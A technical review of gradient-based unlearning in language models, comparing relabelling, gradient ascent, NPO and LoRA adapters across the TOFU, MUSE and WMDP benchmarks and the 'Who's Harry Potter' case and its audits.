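# Relabelling and Low-Rank Adapters in Gradient-Based Unlearning for Language Models

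## How gradient-based unlearning works and what the two changes alter

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on some of its data. Interest in unlearning for large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text, came from legal concerns as much as engineering ones. European data-protection rules give people a right to have their personal data erased, which is hard to honour if a model can reproduce that data. Publishers have sued over copyrighted text. Some developers also want to remove knowledge, whatever its source, that could help a user build a weapon.

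The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains examples on which the model should behave as before. The most direct solution is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the forget set. Hardly anyone can afford to do this for a large model, especially for every new request, so the retrained model serves mainly as an ideal to measure against. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call unlearning exact when it yields the same distribution of weights, over the randomness of training, as retraining would. Matching the retrained model's answers to a list of test questions is not enough to meet this definition. They also distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, in which an output no longer appears but the influence behind it may still be recoverable. Tests that only question the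 model cannot easily distinguish the two.

Gradient-based unlearning trains the existing model a little further, with the aim of approximating the retrained model. Ordinary training computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. It then uses the gradient of the loss to work out how to change each weight slightly to lower it. Repeating these steps is called gradient descent. Unlearning uses the same procedure with a different loss. Relabelling changes the loss again by giving the model a substitute answer to learn. Low-rank adapters leave the loss unchanged but restrict which weights training can change.

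### The objective

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the common form of the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\,\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\,\ell(y\mid x;\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss on a response to a prompt x, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, while λ sets how much the retain term counts. The most important symbol is $y_f$, the response that the model should give to a forget-set prompt after unlearning. Someone has to choose this response, which may be a refusal such as "I don't know" or the original text with its telling names replaced, as when "Skyball" replaced "Quidditch" in one well-known case. Liu and colleagues see drawbacks in both, because refusals can spread to questions unrelated to the forget set and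 swapped names are hard to tell from ordinary fabrication.

Relabelling is this formula as it stands. The developer fills in a substitute answer for $y_f$ and trains towards it by ordinary descent.

Gradient ascent does without a substitute. It keeps the original answer y and reverses the sign, so that the first term becomes −ℓ(y | x; θ) and training raises the loss on what the model should forget. The intuition is that descent put the material in and ascent should take it out again. On its own it has no retain term (λ is zero). Gradient difference, or GradDiff, puts that term back. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write it as

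$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

with $S_F$ and $S_R$ for the forget and retain sets and w for the weights. They draw one random retain example for each forget example, which keeps the work proportional to the size of the forget set. A close relative replaces the retain loss with a penalty on any drift of the model's predictions away from the original model's, measured on retain-set text by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.

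### Three words

To see what the reversed sign does, suppose a model has received the words "Harry turned to" and gives the next word a probability of 0.90 for "Ron", 0.08 for "Hermione" and 0.02 for "her". The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each word and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With the usual loss, a descent step towards a word moves the logits along a vector with 1 in that word's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the current probabilities. An ascent step moves them the opposite way.

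Ascent on "Ron" therefore pushes the three logits along (−0.10, +0.08, +0.02). Descent towards "her" pushes them along (−0.90, −0.08, +0.98), a vector about ten times as long. If the logits are the only things that can change, and each step has size 1, the probabilities develop like this:

| Steps | Ascent on "Ron": Ron / Hermione / her | Descent towards "her": Ron / Hermione / her |
|---|---|---|
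| 0 | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 / 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.15 / 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.72 / 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.03 / 0.92 |

Ascent starts slowly because its push on "Ron" equals one minus the word's probability, so the first steps have less effect on words the model already gives a high probability. The usual optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, reduce this problem somewhat by rescaling each step by the recent size of the gradient. But the rescaling does not change the proportions within a batch of examples, so the words with the highest probability still count least.

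Each step lowers the logit of "Ron" by more as the word becomes less probable. By the tenth step its probability is below one per cent, and each further step still lowers the logit by almost a full unit. The loss being raised is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, which has no upper limit, so the updates continue even when the word is already very unlikely. This is harmless in the toy example, but a real model computes its logits from weights that it also uses for every other sentence, so further updates keep changing its other predictions after they have stopped achieving anything for "Ron".

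The ascent column also shows where the probability goes. "Hermione" was the model's second choice, so it received four fifths of the first push, and its lead over "her" grew from fourfold to more than eightyfold. Ascent makes the target less likely without specifying a replacement, so the token the model already ranked next takes its place, in this case another name from the same books.

Unlike ascent, descent towards "her" begins with a strong push that fades as "her" approaches certainty, and its loss cannot go below zero. But the last row shows that after ten steps "Ron" still has five times the probability that ascent left it, and still ranks above "Hermione". In this toy example, "Ron" can fall level with "Hermione" but never below it, however long training continues, because each logit falls at a rate set by its own probability. A substitute answer can therefore become the most likely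 one without reversing the old preference, which is one small reason to keep asking whether relabelling removes anything or only hides it.

### Collapse, and a loss with a brake

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analysed the lack of a lower bound on the ascent loss for a simple linear classifier, and also found that the updates do not shrink on examples the model has already forgotten. They observed the problem in a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Llama-2, on the TOFU benchmark as well. Under plain ascent, the model's general performance soon fell to zero. Its forgetting score rose briefly and then fell too, and its answers turned into gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. On the smallest forgetting task, ascent performed best after six gradient steps and then declined drastically, with or without a retain term. Stopping early is possible,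 but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), still works on the original answer but makes the push fade. It comes from preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse response to the same prompt; NPO keeps only the worse one. With $\pi_\theta$ for the current model's probability of the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model's, the loss is

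$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which equals 1 at the start and goes towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. As β approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into ascent.

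How much NPO shrinks an update depends on the length of the answer. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a single word whose probability has dropped from 0.90 to 0.01 still gets a weight of 0.78. For an answer of twenty words that have all dropped that far, the ratio is a product of twenty small numbers and the weight is about 1/4000. NPO therefore starts exactly as ascent does and slows down only when a whole answer has become improbable. Like ascent, it provides no replacement answer. For logistic regression, assuming the forget examples have little to do with each other, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent and only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so NPO still diverges, but much more slowly.

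NPO did well on TOFU when it had a retain term. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that passed the forgetting test and largely kept the model's other abilities. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting score and utility, but raising it to 5 lowered the forgetting score again. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. If so, the retain set partly replaces substitute answers, which would also have shown the model what form an answer should take.

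### LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight of the model change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does not. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original weight matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The shared dimension r is the rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model begins unchanged. A constant factor scales the product.

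A low-rank adapter trains far fewer values than the full weight matrix contains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which builds on LoRA, gives the number of trainable values as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, and uses a width of 4096 and a rank of 8 as its example. For a square matrix of that width, the adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable values, or 0.39% of the full matrix's 16,777,216 entries. The share can be even lower across a whole model, because developers need not put an adapter on every matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and trained as little as 0.01% of the total.

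LoRA greatly reduces the memory the optimizer needs, but it does not reduce everything in proportion to the number of trainable values. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. For the 4096-wide matrix, that is about 33.6 million extra numbers under full fine-tuning and 131,072 under LoRA. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about the size of the frozen model. The file that stores a fine-tuned version shrank by a factor of roughly 10,000.

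Computing time fell much less. Training went from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on each processor, which Hu and colleagues report as a 25% speedup. The gain is limited because every example still has to pass through the entire frozen model, and the error signal has to travel back through it to reach the adapters. LoRA only skips computing the gradients of the frozen weights. An unlearning method that adds a retain example for every forget example roughly doubles the number of passes, and LoRA doesn't reduce that number. Efficiency claims in this literature therefore need to be specific about which resource is saved.

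Low-rank adapters are also reversible, which is convenient elsewhere but a drawback for unlearning. Hu and colleagues note that a user can add BA into $W_0$ for deployment and later subtract it to recover the original matrix. If a developer ships an unlearning adapter as a separate file, users can restore the old model and all its knowledge by deleting that file. Once the adapter is merged into the weights, only someone with a copy of it can restore the model this way. Merging alone doesn't establish how much of the old knowledge can still be extracted from the merged weights.

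### Two hypotheses

The case for relabelling rests on the claim that giving the model a target prevents collapse. The toy example makes this plausible, since the loss on a substitute answer has a minimum and its gradient shrinks as the model approaches it, but the experimental evidence is easy to overrate. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on TOFU with a retain loss and either subtracted or added the forget-set loss, at a range of weightings. Subtracting it, which is GradDiff, hurt general performance more and moved the model further from its starting point at every weighting. This is good evidence against reversing the sign of the loss, but it doesn't support relabelling, because the runs that added the loss trained the model on the original answers it was supposed to forget. (Huang and colleagues do this deliberately, letting the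 model memorize the forget set and then moving its weights in the opposite direction.) Ascent does not always end in collapse either. In one of their ascent runs on Llama-2-7B, utility was 0.633, against 0.635 before unlearning. Whether the model collapses depends on how much it has to forget and when training stops.

Even if the claim is true, unlearning also requires that the original answer be hard to recover. A model can stay fluent and reliably give the substitute answer, but still produce the original when the question is rephrased or after a little further training.

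For adapters, the corresponding hypothesis is that a small update limits damage. If a matrix can change along only eight directions, the change should be less able to disturb unrelated abilities. Hu and colleagues offer some support for using a low rank, since they found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3 to learn new tasks. But those tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, differ from erasing facts, which may need a higher rank. Rank also limits only the number of directions a change can take, not its size. A loss with no lower bound can keep pushing the weights along eight directions as it did along 4096, although ascent inside adapters also has problems of its own.

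The hypotheses need separate tests. Comparing full fine-tuning under gradient ascent with an adapter trained on relabelled data changes both the loss and the trainable weights, so either could explain a better result. An informative comparison changes only one of them and gives each arm its own learning rate, because a rate that suits training all the weights may not suit training 0.39% of them. The results also depend heavily on how forgetting is measured, and most of the experiments use one or more of three benchmarks.

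### TOFU

To build TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Their first attempt gave GPT-4 too much freedom, so most of the authors were born in the 1970s, especially in 1975, and wrote books with "whispers" or "tides" in the title. For the final version, the researchers fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They then fine-tuned a model on all 200 authors and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%).

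Because the authors are invented, the model can have learned the facts about them only from this fine-tuning, not from its earlier training. This also makes it practical to train the ideal model for comparison, by fine-tuning the same base model on the retained authors alone.

The comparison uses the truth ratio, which is the average probability a model gives to five false answers to a question, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrased true answer, with both adjusted for length. If an invented author writes historical fiction, a model that has learned this gives "romance" a low probability, so the ratio is small. The true answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of truth ratios on the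 forget set for the unlearned model and for a model that never saw that set. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success. Without unlearning, comparing a model trained on all the authors with one trained on all but a tenth of them gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Model utility combines three scores: the probability of the right answer, word overlap with that answer, and truth ratio. Each is measured on three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one score near zero makes the overall utility low.

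None of the tested methods passed with the 1% forget set, even after ten epochs (passes through the forget set). On the larger sets, models that forgot well became unusable. One sample answer from the variant with the KL penalty ended in "running running running". GradDiff did most of its damage to knowledge close to the forget set. Word overlap fell sharply on the retained authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. Zhang and colleagues later reported that some of the same baselines do pass at 1%. They used the chat version of Llama-2 and evaluated each method at its peak forget quality, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

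That discrepancy points to a weakness of the score. A method can score well if it is measured when its model briefly resembles the retrained one, even if the model collapses with further unlearning. A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and a test with less data detects fewer differences. The 1% forget set has 40 questions from two authors, while the 10% set has 400 from twenty, so a pass at 1% is weaker evidence. The score also covers only one statistic on one kind of question, and it does not test whether the facts can be recovered. Maini and colleagues add that TOFU provides the exact forget and retain sets, which someone dealing with a real request would first have to find.

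### MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses larger amounts of real text. Its News set consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. Its Books set has the Harry Potter novels to forget and pages from a fan encyclopedia to retain, which tests whether a model can lose the text of the novels and still know about their world. For each set, Lee, Huang and colleagues chose a base model that had not seen the material, then fine-tuned one copy on everything and another on the retain set only. The second copy is the retrained model used for comparison.

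The evaluation covers six properties. The first is verbatim recall, measured by how much the model's continuation of a passage's opening overlaps with the real text. The second is the same overlap for answers to questions about the content. The third is privacy leakage, measured with a membership inference attack, which guesses from the model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. The score compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on the retrained model, and the target is zero. A strongly negative score means that traces of the passage remain, while a strongly positive one means that the model has become abnormally bad at predicting it, which also reveals the removal. The last three properties are knowledge of the retain set, how well that knowledge holds up as the forget set grows, and how well it holds up when requests arrive one after another.

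On News, Lee and colleagues obtained these scores for the losses discussed so far:

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
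| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

The retrained model does not score zero on text it never saw, because it can guess a plausible continuation and answer some questions from general knowledge. A score of 0.0 is therefore a symptom of breakdown. Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the end of the first epoch in which retain-set knowledge fell below the retrained model's 55.0, so ascent and NPO both fell from about 55 to zero within a single epoch. For NPO, this is hard to reconcile with the results on TOFU, since the brake alone did not prevent the breakdown on long news text with β at 0.1.

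In the last row, NPO with a retain loss removed nearly all verbatim recall but left most of the knowledge, which scored 54.6 compared with 63.9 before unlearning. Anyone who checked only for copied passages would have called that a success. The privacy column can also mislead, because plain ascent has the best value among the four unlearned models even though it destroyed the model.

MUSE's original results provide no evidence for or against the two hypotheses. None of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues compared trains the model towards a substitute answer. MUSE also measures only the model's outputs and loss, and Lee and colleagues list probes of its internal activations among the things they left out.

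### WMDP

The third benchmark tests the removal of a capability rather than of particular documents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are proxies because publishing questions about how to make a weapon would help someone make one. Specialists instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part, borders on it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores low on these questions while its scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stay the same.

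Nobody knows which training documents gave a model its knowledge of virology, so the forget set has to be a substitute for them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses the benchmark's collections of specialist papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and measures utility on MMLU.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge. The first inference is less reliable after unlearning than before it. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model can score this low because it has lost the knowledge, has learned to avoid the topic, or can no longer handle such questions at all. MMLU can detect the last case but does not distinguish the other two. Li and colleagues attacked their own method, which steers the model's internal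 activations, and reported that the attack did not recover the knowledge. Liu and colleagues, surveying later work on unlearning in general, list several studies that recovered supposedly forgotten information through further training or adversarial prompts.

WMDP also lacks a retrained model, so nobody knows what the right score would be. A model that had never seen the specialist papers might still answer a fair number of the questions from textbook biology, in which case a fall to 25% would mean the unlearned model had forgotten too much.

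## Who's Harry Potter: training on generic next words

Relabelling in language models is older than all three benchmarks. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter novels by giving every token of the text a new label. The two worked at Microsoft and believed theirs was the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models. Their evidence looks thin by later standards, and the model did badly on several harder tests. But because they explained how they made each label and released the model, their work has been audited unusually well.

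### Why they did not reverse the loss

Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent and reported, without figures, that it did not give promising results on the novels. They explain why with a line in which Harry introduces himself by saying "Hello. My name is", followed by "Harry". The name already appears earlier in the sentence, so it can be predicted without knowing the books. Raising the loss on "Harry" therefore damages the model's grasp of "my name is" and does little to its knowledge of the plot. Most words in a novel are similarly predictable from general knowledge of the language, so ascent over a whole book mostly damages the model's ability to predict ordinary English.

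The paper also describes the problem in the toy example above, where lowering the probability of "Ron" raises that of "Hermione". Both arguments are plausible, but the paper gives no scores for gradient ascent, so it doesn't show how much better relabelling performed than gradient ascent.

### Where the labels come from

Eldan and Russinovich asked what a model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would have predicted at each position, rather than lowering the probability of the books' own words. They call that model's prediction the generic prediction. No such version of Llama-2 existed, and pretraining one would have taken about the same 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) as the original, so they had to estimate its predictions from the model they had.

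One estimate begins with the opposite of unlearning. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it turned to Harry Potter with very little prompting. This reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing before it mentions the novels. If a word's logit is higher in the reinforced copy than in the baseline model, the word probably owes something to the books. The formula subtracts a multiple of that increase:

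$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Each v is a list of logits, one for every possible next token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a token whose logit fell in the reinforced copy keeps its baseline value. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5.

The formula does little where "Ron" is already almost certain, because more training on the books hardly raises its logit and leaves almost nothing to subtract. It can also backfire if the reinforced model has learned that "Hermione" fits a particular scene better than "Ron", because the formula then lowers the logit for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" further ahead.

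The other estimate uses a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list names and expressions peculiar to the books, with a replacement for each. This produced about 1,500 "anchor terms" with generic translations. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Felix Felicis" became "Fortune Elixir" and "Harry" became "Jon". They ran the translated text through the baseline model and recorded its predictions. After "Harry Potter studies" the model favours "magic", but after the same phrase with an ordinary name it might favour "art". They then trained the model to predict the ordinary continuation after the original words.

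The labels that the model learns are therefore predictions, not words looked up in the dictionary. In a sample of the training data, the label in place of one "Harry" is "Jack", although the dictionary has "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich rejected the simpler trick of making the model treat "Harry" as "Jon" internally, because a user could swap the names in the prompt, swap them back in the answer, and recover the whole story. They wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts".

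### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Replacing names creates a new problem when a name occurs twice. Suppose Harry says, "Hi, my name is Harry." In the translated text, the speaker is Jon, so the model correctly predicts "Jon" as the second name. But the training input keeps the original words, so the model would learn that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such labels made the model's completions inconsistent.

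They dealt with this in two ways. They left repeat appearances of an anchor term within a block of text out of the loss, so the model learned nothing at those positions. They also lowered the logits of translations whose anchor terms had appeared earlier in the block, which made "Jon" less likely to become a label once "Harry" had appeared.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more principled fix in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. They move the probability that the model gives to the replacement name back to the original name, so that the passage stays about the same person and only the facts change. They found that without this step, the trained model could switch to a different subject in the middle of an answer.

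### Combining the estimates

In the final procedure, the baseline model receives a translated block of 512 tokens and the reinforced model receives the same block in the original. The formula stays the same except that the baseline logits now come from the translated text:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

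The token with the highest result becomes the label. Some invented logits show why this works better than either estimate alone. Take a sentence about Harry leaving Dumbledore's office that breaks off at "On his way to find", and let α be 5:

| Next word | Baseline, original text | Reinforced, original text | Formula without dictionary | Baseline, translated text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
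| Ron | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | −32.0 |
| Hermione | 8.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −38.5 |
| the | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Without the dictionary, "Ron" remains the label, which is the backfiring case described above. With the dictionary, the baseline model's input no longer contains the names that made "Ron" so likely. The reinforced model's logit is then far higher than the baseline's for both friends, so "The" becomes the label.

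The translated text alone would have been enough in this example. The reinforced model matters more for words that fit the world of the books but may not be in the dictionary. In the published sample, "gaze" replaces "wands" as the label in "They directed their wands".

Eldan and Russinovich tested each estimate separately. The reinforced model alone never reduced familiarity with the books enough, and it had no effect on basic prompts such as one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could match the combined method's familiarity score, but it reduced general ability more. The score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell to 0.54, compared with 0.56 for the combined method. The score on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, fell to 0.61, compared with about 0.66. So the dictionary produced most of the forgetting, and adding the reinforced model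 helped preserve general ability. This result is useful for relabelling in general because the runs differ only in how the labels were made and in the settings chosen for each.

The method has no retain set, which is surprising because the methods in the previous section depended heavily on one. The generic labels probably serve part of the same purpose. Where the books don't affect the next word, the generic label is roughly what the model would have predicted anyway, so training on it should preserve the model's predictions on ordinary language.

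### Cost, and which weights changed

The training text consisted of the novels, at 2.1 million tokens, and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The abstract puts the fine-tuning at about one GPU-hour, but two is closer, since the paper's introduction and Microsoft's description of the released model both give about half an hour on four A100 processors. Neither figure seems to include the work of producing the labels or training the reinforced model, which took three epochs on the same text, compared with two for the unlearning. Even several times two GPU-hours would be negligible beside the 184,000 used for pretraining.

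*Who's Harry Potter* doesn't state explicitly whether all the weights were trained. It doesn't mention adapters, and Microsoft's description names only general training software. The repository for Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter* contains no adapter file, only a single 27-gigabyte weight file, which is about the size of a full model of this kind at four bytes per weight. This isn't proof, because an adapter merged into the model would leave a file of the same size. But using a low-rank adapter would have supported the paper's claim that its method takes little compute, so the lack of any mention makes full fine-tuning by far the most likely reading. If so, this case tests relabelling without LoRA.

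### The results they reported

Eldan and Russinovich measured "familiarity" with the novels in two ways. The completion score used 300 prompts that GPT-4 wrote from random passages, such as a sentence about Harry returning to class that stops before naming his friends. GPT-4 then graded the model's completions. A detail unique to the books scored five times as much as a typical theme, such as wizardry, that the prompt had not suggested, and anything weaker scored zero. The probability score used 30 prompts. The researchers sorted the likely next tokens by hand into generic and book-specific ones, then averaged the total probability of the book-specific tokens across prompts.

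| Training steps | Familiarity (completions) | Familiarity (probabilities) | "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.2241 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.663 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.2189 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0.676 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.0764 | 0.416 | 0.560 | 0.665 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.0000 | 0.414 | 0.557 | 0.657 |

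In the paper's main comparison, the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 0.439 to 0.416, and the score on HellaSwag fell from 0.577 to 0.560. (The starting score for ARC-Challenge differs by 0.001 between two of the paper's tables.) These scores were measured after 80 steps of training, when "magic" still had a probability of 0.0764, but the released model was trained for 120 steps. By then all seven benchmarks were between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points below their starting values. These losses are small, and much smaller than the collapses under ascent, though the abstract's phrase "almost unaffected" slightly understates them.

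Most of the fall in familiarity came within the first 20 steps, when the probability of "magic" had barely changed, so average familiarity can be low even if the model has hardly changed on some prompts. A model gives at least a little probability to every token in its vocabulary, so "magic" still had some probability when it was listed at 0.0000. The zeros probably mark tokens below a cut-off. For a prompt that should end in "Dumbledore", the original model's two listed tokens have probabilities of 0.7185 and 0.2815, which add up to exactly one, so the researchers must have removed the less likely tokens and rescaled the rest.

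On other prompts, as in the toy example, the old answer became the second most likely. After "he felt the scar on his", in a sentence about the Defense against the Dark Arts class, the probability of the first token of "forehead" fell from 1.0000 to 0.1897, and that of "hand" rose to 0.6210. No other token had a probability close to either.

Eldan and Russinovich found that GPT-4 judged the completions inaccurately, so they checked the final model's completions by hand. They reported a few leaks. When asked to name famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. It also still supplied the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. They thought such leaks showed no deeper knowledge than one might get from Wikipedia, and suspected that their training text had not covered everything Llama-2 had learned about Harry Potter from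 other sources.

### Invented answers

The unlearned model rarely gave an answer such as "I don't know." It described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and listed a talking cat and a dragon as his best friends. In their blog post about the work, *Who's Harry Potter? Making LLMs Forget*, Eldan and Russinovich attribute this to Llama-2's own tendency to make up answers about unfamiliar people.

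The labels are also part of the explanation. Each one comes from a passage about a single stand-in, so the model learns to continue as if Harry were that person. Liu and colleagues instead averaged the predictions for 20 replacement names. Different people have different birthplaces and jobs, so the average favours no particular fact, and answers such as "I don't know" become more likely. In their tests on real people with Wikipedia pages, over 90% of the resulting model's answers indicated that the information was unavailable.

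The averaging had a cost of its own. On TOFU, one replacement name came closer to the retrained model than many did, because a retrained model also makes fairly confident guesses. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that behaves as though it had never seen the material and one that avoids making things up. (Later methods chose plausible falsehoods as substitute answers on purpose.)

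### What the audits found

Eldan and Russinovich wrote that only adversarial testing could properly check an unlearned model, and invited others to try. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) did so within the month. It selected the book passages and questions on which unlearning seemed to have changed the model least, so its results do not give a failure rate for the books as a whole. GPT-4 rated 5.3% of the continuations sampled from the selected passages as close to the real story.

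Some answers in that audit gave correct facts under a false title. The model attributed the spell "Alohomora" to an invented "Magic for Good" series but explained that it unlocks doors. It placed Gringotts Bank in a "Harry Roper" series but had a dragon guarding the vaults. A model that had not been trained on the books might guess the dragon, since dragons guard treasure in much of fantasy, but it could hardly guess what the spell does. For the spell, training had weakened the link between the fact and the title without removing the fact.

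Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined the model more broadly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. When they repeated the familiarity test, the model scored 77% below the original Llama-2, compared with a drop of about 98% in Eldan and Russinovich's own figures. Lynch and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 as the grader, which may account for some of the difference. The gap shows how much this kind of score can vary between evaluations.

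Some of their findings support the method. The unlearned model's familiarity with the series stayed below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, although Llama-2 did poorly in those languages to begin with. The training also reduced familiarity more than instructing the original model to feign ignorance did. But adversarial prompts and background information about the series restored some of the lost familiarity. A limited amount of further training on the books brought the familiarity score close to the original model's starting level, though not to the level of an original model given the same training.

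Results on trivia questions were very different. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on questions with short answers, and only a little worse when it had to choose between two answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score overstates how well this particular method works, because a model scores higher by writing names and terms from the novels, which relabelling trains it not to do. A model can choose between A and B without writing any of those words.

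They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original, and on hard ones the gap was fairly small. The unlearned model had lost familiarity with four of five neighbouring subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had expected such losses and assumed that fine-tuning on the related material would reverse them.

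Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, looked at probabilities instead of finished answers. Unlearning made correct answers to questions about the novels less likely, but they were still clearly more likely than wrong ones. Adversarial prompts that contained no information about the answers drew 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. The researchers concluded that the text was still in the weights. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that token probabilities might reveal knowledge that their prompts had missed.

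As with WMDP, these audits had no retrained model to show how much knowledge should remain, because nobody could retrain Llama-2 without the books. In another experiment, Eldan and Russinovich added the books to the training of Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model that had learned from synthetic text alone, and then unlearned them. They could have used the original Phi-1.5 as a control, but reported only that the results resembled those for Llama-2. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses the novels as a test case, trains two small models of the same size, one with the novels and one without.

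TOFU does provide a retrained model. Liu and colleagues tested the method there, rebuilding it from its description because they could not obtain the code. Their version failed on forget quality when it had to forget a tenth of the invented authors. A version that restored the original names, added an explicit instruction to use the replacement person's facts, and trained on the names themselves did pass, also without retain data. The failure was therefore at least partly due to how Eldan and Russinovich built their labels, and it does not count against name replacement itself.

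### Beyond fiction

Harry Potter may have been an unusually easy target for this approach. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the novels are full of distinctive names and expressions, which gave the method something to replace, and that GPT-4 probably drew on its own knowledge of the books when it compiled the dictionary. In preliminary experiments, they found that extraction could still work without that knowledge, but they left a thorough study to others.

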